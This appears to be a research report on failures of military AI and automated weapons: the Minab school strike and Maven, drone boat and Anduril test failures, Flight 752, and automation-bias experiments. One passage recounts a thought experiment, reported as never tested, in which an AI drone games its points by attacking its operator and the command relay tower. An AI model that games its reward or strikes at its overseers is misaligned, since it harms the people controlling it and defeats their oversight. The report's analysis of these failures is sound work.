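In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and comparing them with the aims of an operation. Maven, which combines more than 150 data inputs, cut much of this work to several minutes. Someone entered the Minab site with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

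The officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Perhaps a screen that combines so many sources gives the impression that something has already compared them. This differs a little from the automation bias researchers have measured in experiments, because the staff may have relied on a check that Maven was not making.

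Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

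Even if Palantir's reply is accurate, Maven could still have a design problem, as the large screens on the Vincennes did. It would have one if its users could not easily see how old the information on a target was.

Earlier leaks had played down the role of software. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who agreed. These accounts are compatible with the later ones, because people had failed to correct the classification for years, and too much trust in Maven could explain why nobody caught the mistake at the end.

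Reports also differ about Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used with Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes that Claude suggested the school as a target.

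### The checks that people did not make

The Pentagon had specialists whose job was to prevent this kind of mistake. They worked with commanders to make sure targets were military sites and helped draw up "no strike" lists that included schools, according to Michigan Public (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, people with direct knowledge told Bloomberg.

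The officials involved in the inquiry said no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. They blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. Even with the old team of ten, each member would have had about 100 first-day targets, so the team's usefulness would have depended on how early planners brought it in.

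Commanders can also order "target vetting", in which officials check the intelligence behind a target and look at new images. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this step for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but whether it used this optional process remains unclear, according to The Decoder.

### How reliable the leaks are

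| Statement | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|
| The building had become a school years earlier | Satellite images and the school's website |
| The official target database had serious deficiencies | GAO, in public, in 2020 |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019 | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
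| Centcom's civilian-protection team shrank from ten to one | Unnamed people with direct knowledge |
| No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| No evidence shows that Maven was at fault | A Palantir spokesperson |
| The school was on an active missile base | Admiral Cooper, testifying to Congress |

Officials who worked on the inquiry are well placed to know what it found, but they chose what to tell reporters and said they could not share everything. Readers cannot check whether the officials left out findings that supported a different conclusion. Many of the articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

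Accounts disagree about why the building was a target. Bloomberg's sources said that the database listed it as a naval facility. People familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory, possibly because it was confused with a nearby arms depot, according to Newser. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

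These differences affect what needs fixing. A better database could correct an old label or a mix-up between two buildings, but it would help much less with a mistaken report of where a commander was, which someone would have to verify shortly before the strike.

### What changed without an official report

Palantir made the most specific repair. After the strike, it built a tool into Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already caught some anomalies, but the published account gives no figures for missed errors or false alarms. The tool could also make staff more likely to assume that the software will catch their mistakes.

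Palantir could learn about the problem without a published report because some of its employees are former senior military officials who work at Centcom's headquarters with high-level security clearances. But the company was also under public pressure. By 12 March, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats had written to the Pentagon about the strike, and the House members asked about Maven by name in their letter, according to Air Force Times. Either the employees' access or the public pressure could explain the new tool.

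One idea targeting experts favour is to compare targets automatically with public sites such as Google Maps, so that a person can review any mismatch. In June the Pentagon announced an effort to use AI agents for similar checks. The publication of Bloomberg's article about the analyst's note cannot have prompted this effort, because the article already mentions the announcement, although The Decoder describes the announcement as coming after the article.

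Other changes are harder to connect to the strike. The April doctrine has an updated section on reducing civilian injuries, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a "key update". In October Centcom held a symposium on preventing civilian harm. Neither shows that Centcom has replaced the specialists it lost.

Secrecy may have limited learning inside the military too. Officials told CNN that the strike went through only part of the standard review, according to the Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026). Staff did assess the damage, but that assessment covers only whether the missiles hit and destroyed the intended target, and by that measure the attack on the school was a success. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also cites CNN's finding that the Pentagon delayed the intelligence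 review. The people who maintain target files may therefore have waited longer to learn what went wrong.

### The UN mission

The UN mission published its findings on 17 September without waiting for the Pentagon. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that US forces had meant to hit the school building while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", and had been reckless about that risk. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) describes the conclusion more broadly, saying that the US intentionally targeted the school.

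The mission cited civil society organisations that considered outdated intelligence the most likely cause of the mistake. Its report therefore adds a legal judgment but does little to confirm the leaked details. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians".

### Congress tries to get the report

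One of Bloomberg's sources said the investigator submitted the report in April, but in May Cooper told Congress only that the inquiry was nearing its end. Both statements could be true if Centcom was still reviewing the report. Egypt Independent reported that in July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what had gone wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a repeat.

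At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Minab strike fits that warning, since the usual steps for approving a target did not stop it.

In June, senators had already sought to restrict Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon hands over its investigation, through a provision in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

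The House provision requires only that the report be shared internally with a committee, not published, and the 30 days start when the report is complete. The Pentagon could therefore delay the deadline by leaving the report unfinished. In October it still called the investigation ongoing, although officials had told Bloomberg that it had been nearly finished for months.

The leaks influenced this political pressure. On 15 October Senator Kirsten Gillibrand cited Bloomberg's reporting when she called the delay "disgraceful", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. But the pressure had not produced a law by early December, when the defence bill was still in final negotiations, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

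The next Congress may press the Pentagon harder. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. As committee leaders, they could call hearings and demand documents, which they could not do by writing letters.

### What only the full report could settle

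By 5 December, 280 days had passed since the strike. The Navy took longer than that to publish its Gettysburg investigation, so the delay alone does not prove a cover-up. But sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections, which is a political date, not a military one. The same sources said nobody had made a final decision on timing.

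The Army handled another investigation from the same war differently. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, and in mid-November the Army briefed some of their families on its findings. The Army did not publish that report either, but CBS News obtained a redacted copy of nearly 400 pages (*Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*). The comparison is imperfect because the dead were Americans and the enemy fired the weapon. Still, it shows that the military can prepare an unclassified account of a failure within nine months, even when fighting with Iran might resume.

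The Pentagon has a reasonable case for withholding some of the Minab report. If Iran knew which of its sites the US had misclassified, it could move weapons into buildings that American planners believed harmless. That risk would justify removing the entries for other targets, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the disconnected database or the staff cuts, which Iran can already read about.

The report could establish what Maven displayed about the Minab site, whether anyone saw the date of the intelligence, and who decided to leave out the civilian-protection specialists. Maven's records, if investigators kept them, would be better evidence than officials' recollections. The report could also show whether Centcom carried out the optional vetting and whether a commander received the warnings about old files.

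The number of other first-day targets with equally old files would be an even more useful finding. If only Minab's file was that old, correcting it and adding a check might be enough. If dozens were, the military may have avoided other disasters partly by luck, and would need to re-examine its whole target list before another campaign. Investigators may not have looked beyond Minab, in which case even the complete report would not answer this.

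## Failures disclosed by reporters, foreign governments and international inquiries

Most of what the public knows about the Minab strike came from unnamed officials. Other failures have also become public outside the formal American system of investigations and test reports, through reporters, foreign ministers, civil aviation investigators, a conference talk and a UN panel. Such sources sometimes reveal what a military or manufacturer would rather not publish, but one well-known account described a failure that never happened. The people who disclose a failure also decide how much to tell, and readers seldom have a full report to check their account against.

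### The drone boats off California

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed US Navy speedboat out of a Californian harbour when the speedboat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident about a week later. The Navy said the speedboat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. It did not answer when the reporter asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command, and it would not confirm the speedboat's model.

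Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* gave a much fuller explanation. According to the extract in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), crews were supposed to keep the speedboat's autonomy software off until the boat was far out to sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock keeping the software off. The software then tried to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, which was presumably impossible at the end of a tow rope. The speedboat swerved back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. For reasons that remain unclear, the speedboat then turned back towards the captain, and another towboat had to move between them. The captain could not take control of the speedboat.

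The safety investigation blamed the operator's mistake, but engineers also changed the design. They added a physical button that blocks accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. Rival companies were also to start sharing safety lessons. The investigation is a more likely cause of these changes than the press coverage, because the Navy had not given reporters enough detail for anyone to suggest a button. The Navy had also halted the activity for a safety review before DefenseScoop published its story.

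A second accident followed in July. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, describes how one drone boat stalled and another hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos, which two sources verified. The videos are strong evidence of the collision but not of its cause. For the cause, Reuters relied on one unnamed person, who blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error. The Navy and the boats' makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment.

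After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which had supplied the autonomy software on the boat that capsized the boat towing it in June. Reuters was the first to report the collision and the pause, so its article cannot have caused the pause. DefenseScoop's earlier story might have added pressure, but nobody has shown that it did.

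### Anduril's failed trials

In November 2025, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal published investigations of Anduril, which makes the Altius drone. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* drew on an Air Force summary of tests that month at a base in Florida. One Altius nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground after an aircraft released it, and a second spiralled to earth in a separate test soon afterwards.

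The Wall Street Journal described a May 2025 Navy trial after reading a Navy report on it, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints part of the article. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril's Lattice software when boats rejected their instructions and began idling. Personnel worked overnight to tow them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m. In the follow-up report, four sailors wrote that Anduril had misguided the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

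Anduril responded with an essay about its approach to testing. The company runs thousands of tests a year and admits that "we do fail … a lot", according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It argued that reporters had picked out a handful of setbacks and ignored the context. For example, a video showed its Ghost X reconnaissance helicopter spinning out of control during an exercise in Germany. Anduril said it had found and fixed the cause, and that soldiers then flew the aircraft successfully in the same exercise. One brigade flew nearly 400 sorties with it.

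This is a reasonable defence of testing. The Sergeant York's history shows what can happen when an army tests too little and too late, and a company whose trials never failed would probably be running easy ones. But it is a weaker defence of a weapon already on sale. Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready and sent Altius drones to Ukraine and Taiwan, so a fault that is useful for the developer to find may also be an urgent problem for soldiers who already have the drone.

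Anduril also did not publish the figures that would show whether the crashes were unusual. A spokesperson called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but did not give the results. Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed. The essay describes a software fault that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, and a successful flight two days later. That example does not explain why a drone would fall 8,000 feet.

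Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told Semafor that the bad news came from disrupting an industry, and that the company's rivals "should try to knock us down a peg". Rivals may well have encouraged some of the coverage. They have no reason to tell reporters about Anduril's successful tests, so their involvement would make the selection of stories less representative, but the Air Force's test summary and the sailors' warning would be no less authentic.

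On the day of the Florida tests, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. The purchase is weak evidence of how the Pentagon reacts to crashes or to their public disclosure, because the public had not yet heard about the crashes and officials had presumably prepared the contract before they happened. DroneXL (2025) nonetheless treats the purchase as evidence that the Pentagon rewards failure.

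The press reports most clearly affected what Anduril published. It posted its essay after Reuters had asked for comment. Earlier that month it had posted a video of another of its drones, the Omen, crashing. But Anduril chose which failures to show, and a video of a crash reveals much less than a complete list of test results.

### The gun that killed nine soldiers in South Africa

On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns in a line, 20 metres apart, were firing at ground targets on a South African army range. The gun at the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The defence minister told parliament that the gun fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second (Lekota 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). A later press account gives eight shells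 in two seconds.

The gun had computerised controls, and early coverage such as The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility of a software glitch. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during earlier trials. He also said he had been told that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned the design was unsuitable for fully automatic control. South Africa had automated its guns without Oerlikon's help while under an arms embargo.

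The army's board of inquiry instead found that a mechanical link between the gun's hand controls and the gearbox that turns it had broken, according to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it or provided instructions for maintaining the pins. If this is right, a private warning to the gun's other owners might have prevented the deaths without public disclosure.

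The board's finding makes the accident poor evidence about autonomous weapons. The guns were in manual mode that day, and the police also ruled out a software fault. Lekota said that crews clamp the barrel in position when firing in manual mode, but his account does not explain why the clamp failed to hold. In *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), Young argued that the physical end-stops that should have kept the gun from turning too far seemed to be missing. That would suggest negligence, which both the board and the police had ruled out.

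The full report might have settled this. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) says that Lekota had promised to publish the results as soon as possible, but that by mid-January 2008 the ministry had not released the board's finished report, and an opposition party protested. Eight days later Lekota summarised the findings for reporters but did not name the manufacturer. Citing the sensitivity of the incident, a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, told parliament that the head of the armed forces would inform her of the findings personally if she asked. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows the same party still demanding publication.

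The army stopped firing all its 35mm anti-aircraft guns before the board had found the cause, according to a parliamentary reply on the website People's Assembly. It did not need to publish anything to take that precaution. The board also recommended a redesign and a new operational test. Outsiders needed the report most for these changes, because they are slower and more expensive. The minister's summary gave outsiders no way to check whether the army had made them. Engineers did publish a little about their methods. *Accident investigation* (Kirsten, 2008), a conference poster from South Africa's scientific research council, presents the process that the technical committee followed.

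### Iran's report on Flight 752

Civil aviation rules can force a military to disclose more than it would choose to. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. For three days, Iran denied that a missile had hit the airliner. It admitted the shootdown on 11 January, after foreign governments cited intelligence of a missile strike and a video of one appeared.

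Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, which aims to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Iran's civil aviation authority published a factual report in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. According to these reports, the unit had moved its Tor-M1 missile launcher and failed to realign it with north, so the directions it displayed were off by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's airport, but the missile crew mistook it for a target approaching the city. They could not reach their command centre and fired without permission.

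This is an example of bad input data. The radar detected a real aircraft, and the launcher worked well enough to hit it. The report is unusually specific for a public account of a military mistake. Any army with mobile launchers could use it to add an alignment check, and an enemy would learn little from it, because crews can correct the alignment in minutes.

Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents. Its foreign and transport ministers called the final report incomplete and said it contained no hard facts or evidence. The head of Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that Iran had described what the missile crew did without explaining the underlying reasons. Iran's civilian investigators depended on the armed forces for information about the launch, and the armed forces had an interest in limiting the blame to one crew.

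In June 2021, a Canadian forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that Iran planned the shootdown, but it held civil and military authorities responsible for reckless decisions, including leaving the airspace open to airliners while missile crews were on alert. Better crew drills might be enough if a misaligned launcher was the only problem, but if senior officials should have closed the airspace, airliners would still be at risk from a correctly aligned launcher whenever a crew expected an attack.

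An Iranian military court sentenced ten people in 2023. Outsiders know much less about whether missile crews now check their equipment's alignment or whether commanders close the airspace sooner, because the civil aviation rules gave foreign governments no access to the missile unit.

### A Russian robot in Syria

The Uran-9 is a small, tracked Russian combat vehicle with a cannon and anti-tank missiles. A person operates it remotely, so it is not an autonomous weapon system, though it automates some target detection and tracking. Russia tested it in Syria, and in 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described its failures at a military conference in St Petersburg. Defence media in Russia and abroad soon reported his findings.

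Operators had lost contact with the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. They could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away among buildings, although Russia had advertised a range of several kilometres. It could not fire accurately on the move, its cannon sometimes failed, and its sensors had trouble finding targets more than about two kilometres away. Anisimov concluded that such robots would probably not be able to carry out ordinary combat tasks for another 10 to 15 years.

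These findings are more credible than most claims about Russian weapons because they went against the defence ministry's interests and included specific numbers. But Anisimov did not give the number of missions, so the 19 lost connections do not provide a failure rate. Russian officials later said engineers had corrected the faults, and the army accepted the vehicle in 2019. The ministry's own researchers already had the results, so its engineers did not need foreign coverage to learn what to repair. Publication mainly helped foreign analysts, including Russia's adversaries, who learned that the Uran-9 was much less capable than advertised.

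### Kargu-2 and the simulation that never took place

In its 2021 report, the UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya classed the Kargu-2 drone as a lethal autonomous weapon system and said that such weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator. Some readers thought the drone had made the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon.

The passage is ambiguous in at least two ways. It says retreating fighters were "remotely engaged", which could mean that people controlled the attacks. Even if the weapon could attack without a data connection, it may not have done so in any particular attack. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or give evidence of the mode in which it was used. The manufacturer says that an operator must approve an attack. Newspapers nevertheless reported in May 2021 that a drone might have hunted down people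 on its own. The panel had good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but its report does not establish whether a machine chose the targets.

The evidence for the second story was weaker. On 1 June 2023 the *Guardian* reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) identifies the source as Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying air defences, so it attacked the operator who sometimes told it not to destroy them. When ordered to spare the operator, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's commands.

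No such simulation had taken place. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton explained that he had described a thought experiment, though one with a "plausible outcome". The correction came a day later, after news outlets around the world had repeated the story. Some critics of autonomous weapons replied that the case still showed the need for international law. A thought experiment can reveal a risk that testers should look for, but it cannot show that a weapon has failed or how likely it is to fail. Hamilton's seniority made the story believable, but asking for the test's date, software or written results might have exposed the mistake.

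Wood argues that public outrage over failures in testing will lead developers to hide them. In 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their fuel and communications systems when they crossed the international date line. Wood suggests that if the manufacturer had known of the fault and feared the program would be cancelled, it could have avoided flying test aircraft across the line.

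Public disclosure could lead developers to conceal failures, much as Sagan argues that people who fear blame report fewer errors. But the F-22 case is evidence against a strong version of this claim, because the failure became public, engineers fixed the jets quickly, and the programme continued. Anduril also became more open about failed tests, at least in public, after reporters started asking about them. The risk of concealment is probably greater for a small company with one product than for the maker of a fighter that the Air Force has already bought.

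### What Ukraine and its suppliers publish

Ukraine has probably learned more about how drones fail in combat than any other country except Russia, but it publishes little of this. When Reuters asked about Anduril's equipment, the Ukrainian armed forces declined to comment, citing laws on state secrets. Britain's defence ministry said that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with Anduril's Altius drones. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius in 2024 because Russian jamming often cut its communications and kept it from hitting targets. Both accounts could be true, since Britain was describing later deliveries to a different service.

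Suppliers have a commercial reason to emphasise successes. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets. After the critical reports that November, the company acknowledged that the Altius and the original Ghost had struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. It said engineers working with Ukrainian units had redesigned the Ghost in response to those problems. In this case, engineers learned from the failures long before the public heard about them.

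Ukraine has a stronger case for keeping drone failures secret than the Pentagon does after a peacetime test. If Russia knew which frequencies or manoeuvres defeated a drone, it could use them the next day. Russian units already see some drones miss, but they may not know whether the cause was jamming, bad software or an inexperienced operator. Ukraine can share the cause with its suppliers without revealing it to Russia.

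Public evidence is scarcest for drones that choose their own targets. In June 2026, a report cited a claim by drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that Ukrainian forces had tested ten such drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. He said the drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine has not confirmed the claim and officially does not field such weapons.

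According to the journal, this would be, if true, the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people. Newspapers had suggested something similar about the Kargu-2 five years earlier. The new claim is clearer about who made the final decision, but it comes from someone in the industry. The journal's account does not give the number of the ten drones that missed, got lost or attacked the wrong target. A drone that cuts its data link may leave no video or operator's log, so even the unit that launched it may not know whether it failed. Unless such drones record their own decisions and someone recovers the data, there may be no failure record to disclose.

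### How selective disclosure distorts the record

Counting publicised failures is a poor way to compare weapons, because the count depends on how open their makers are. In this invented example, one company publishes some of its failures and another hides nearly all of them:

| | Open company | Secretive company |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Failures | 50 | 20 |
| Failures the public hears about | 10 | 1 |
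| Actual failure rate | 5% | 20% |

A company that discloses its failures can appear ten times worse than a secretive one, even if its weapons fail a quarter as often. Similarly, the United States may appear to have more failures than other countries partly because more Americans can talk about them. A dozen people familiar with the US Navy's drone boats spoke to Reuters, while Ukraine keeps the performance of its weapons secret, and much of what foreigners know about Russia's Uran-9 ground robot comes from one conference talk.

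Dramatic failures are also more likely to become public. The capsized boat was in a harbour, and the Navy had called the Coast Guard and local patrols for help. Someone filmed the Ghost X spinning near soldiers. A classifier that mistakes a tractor for a tank in a laboratory leaves no wreckage or frightened witnesses, though it might kill more people than a crash if an army fielded it. The public record therefore probably overrepresents crashes and underrepresents misidentifications.

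Databases of AI incidents can make the record of failures look more systematic than it is. *U.S. Navy Unmanned Vessel Reportedly Capsized Support Boat After Receiving Inadvertent Command* is entry 1561 in the public AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) combines several of the company's failures in a summary labeled "AI generated". These databases make cases easier to find, but they are unlikely to include failures that no reporter has heard about.

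Repetition also introduces errors. Sherwood News reports that Anduril's counter-drone system started a fire at an airport in California, while RazomUA places what seems to be the same fire in Oregon. Chomsky says that about 100 Altius drones delivered in 2023 came from a $40 million contract, but according to Reuters, Britain announced that contract in 2025. These errors are minor, but the conflicting locations could lead someone to count the same fire twice.

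Repairs are even harder to count than failures. Anduril had a reason to announce that it had fixed the Ghost X, and Russian officials had a reason to announce that the Uran-9 was ready. The Navy did not announce the new button on its drone boats, and the public learned about it from a book. Researchers who relied on announcements would credit the organisations that most wanted to reassure their critics and miss some of the best-documented reforms.

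One good record can show that a particular fault is possible. Iran's report is enough to justify checking a missile launcher's alignment after every move, even though nobody knows how often crews get it wrong. To decide whether to fund that check before better radios or longer training, an army would need to know how common each fault is, which requires records of uneventful launches and near misses as well as failures.

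## Experiments and surveys on human control and on reactions to failure

Experimenters can run the same simulated attack many times, with and without a new display, and count the mistakes. This can help show whether a better display would have prevented a shootdown, which the record of that shootdown cannot show. Researchers have tested several of the remedies that investigators proposed after the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. Their results give some support to clearer displays and better training, and much less to only telling operators that a machine can be wrong. None of these experiments tested whether publishing a failure record helps.

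### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

After the loss of Flight 655, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) traces the programme to a congressional investigation which suggested that emotional stress may have contributed to the loss. In the military's own review, General Crist had also proposed research on stress, so Congress's attention, the internal review or both could have led to the programme's funding.

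The researchers first watched experienced officers handle simulated air defence problems with the Navy's existing displays. The officers confused track numbers, such as recalling 7003 as 7033. They sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, the same mistake the Vincennes's crew had reported to their captain. Some also kept their first judgment of an aircraft regardless of what they learned later. These errors were therefore not unique to the Vincennes's crew.

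The researchers then built a prototype display that left the decisions to the officers but gave them less to remember. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, next to the ranges of its weapons and the ship's. Another listed the evidence for and against the current judgment, along with the assumptions an officer had to accept to believe it.

Eight expert teams, each centred on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, tested a prototype. Every team ran four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype and two without it.

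| Measure | Effect of the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings to aircraft and use of radar to illuminate them | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of basic sensor data | Significantly fewer |

These gains are real, but they are mostly in defending the ship. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the published results include no count of mistaken shots. The researchers also could not tell which panels had helped. The score for defensive actions came from a version of a rating scale that another TADMUS team later reported was hard to get assessors to agree on.

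Johnston, Paris and Smith write in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that training had improved performance under stress in earlier experiments with individuals and small teams, but they do not say by how much. For the programme's last experiment, they cut the full set of courses from about twelve and a half hours to five and a half. The shortened version consisted of a computer course on decisions, a short teamwork workshop, and simulated missions after which the team reviewed its own mistakes. They gave decision making and teamwork priority over stress management, although the programme had begun because of concern about stress.

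The plan was to compare eight six-person teams that had the training and the display with eight that had neither, using four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. By June 1999 only four teams had finished. Even complete results would have been better evidence about the training and display together than about the training itself, because no group was to get the training alone.

The training seems to have come closer to use in the fleet than the displays did. Navy researchers adapted the teamwork workshop for instructors on ships. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer trainer based on the programme's findings. At the time, smaller budgets and crews were shifting the Navy towards training on board. It is unclear how many crews used the workshop or the trainer. The workshop taught crew members to back each other up, which investigators found lacking in the Gettysburg's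 strike group in 2024.

Progress on the displays was slow. In 1988, Admiral Crowe asked for a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Eight years later, Morrison and colleagues wrote that officers with conventional displays still had to infer this. Their revised prototype showed it with an arrow, but in 1999 the prototype was still running on its own, beside a training simulator. Crowe's request was public throughout, so publication was not enough to get it carried out quickly.

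### When people follow bad advice

The TADMUS prototype organised information and left the judgment to officers. Other systems recommend an answer, which saves time but risks automation bias.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied this risk for a planned Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. A strike might involve 128 missiles, and an operator would have to choose which missile to divert if a new target appeared. The researchers gave 64 undergraduates about 90 minutes of training and asked them to make that choice from a printed table. Each student did it once with symbols showing an algorithm's ranking of the three best missiles and once without. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that made the algorithm's recommendation wrong because the algorithm could not take it into account.

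The rankings made students significantly faster but not more accurate overall. Students with the rankings also did significantly worse when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). This may be because the extra intelligence made the problem harder rather than because the ranking misled them, and Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not establish the cause. They cite a clearer comparison of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a computer's advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong.

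Cummings and Guerlain dropped the rankings from their next prototype. The computer would still filter out missiles that could not do the job, such as those without enough fuel, but the operator would choose among the rest. This change did not require an injury or a published failure record, and it was easy to make at that point because the control system did not yet exist.

The largest experiment covered nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten aircraft in partly hidden images, with seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could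 change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that people who know a little about AI trust it too much. That is plausible, but these rates measure how much the AI influenced people's answers. They combine good and bad advice, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

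Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used the same task in *What is Human in Judgment?* to test whether future officers are more careful than the public. In May 2025 they tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%.

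Those percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice was because they include rounds with correct advice. They are shares of 516 and 1,592 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which each group received any AI advice, and roughly half of that advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

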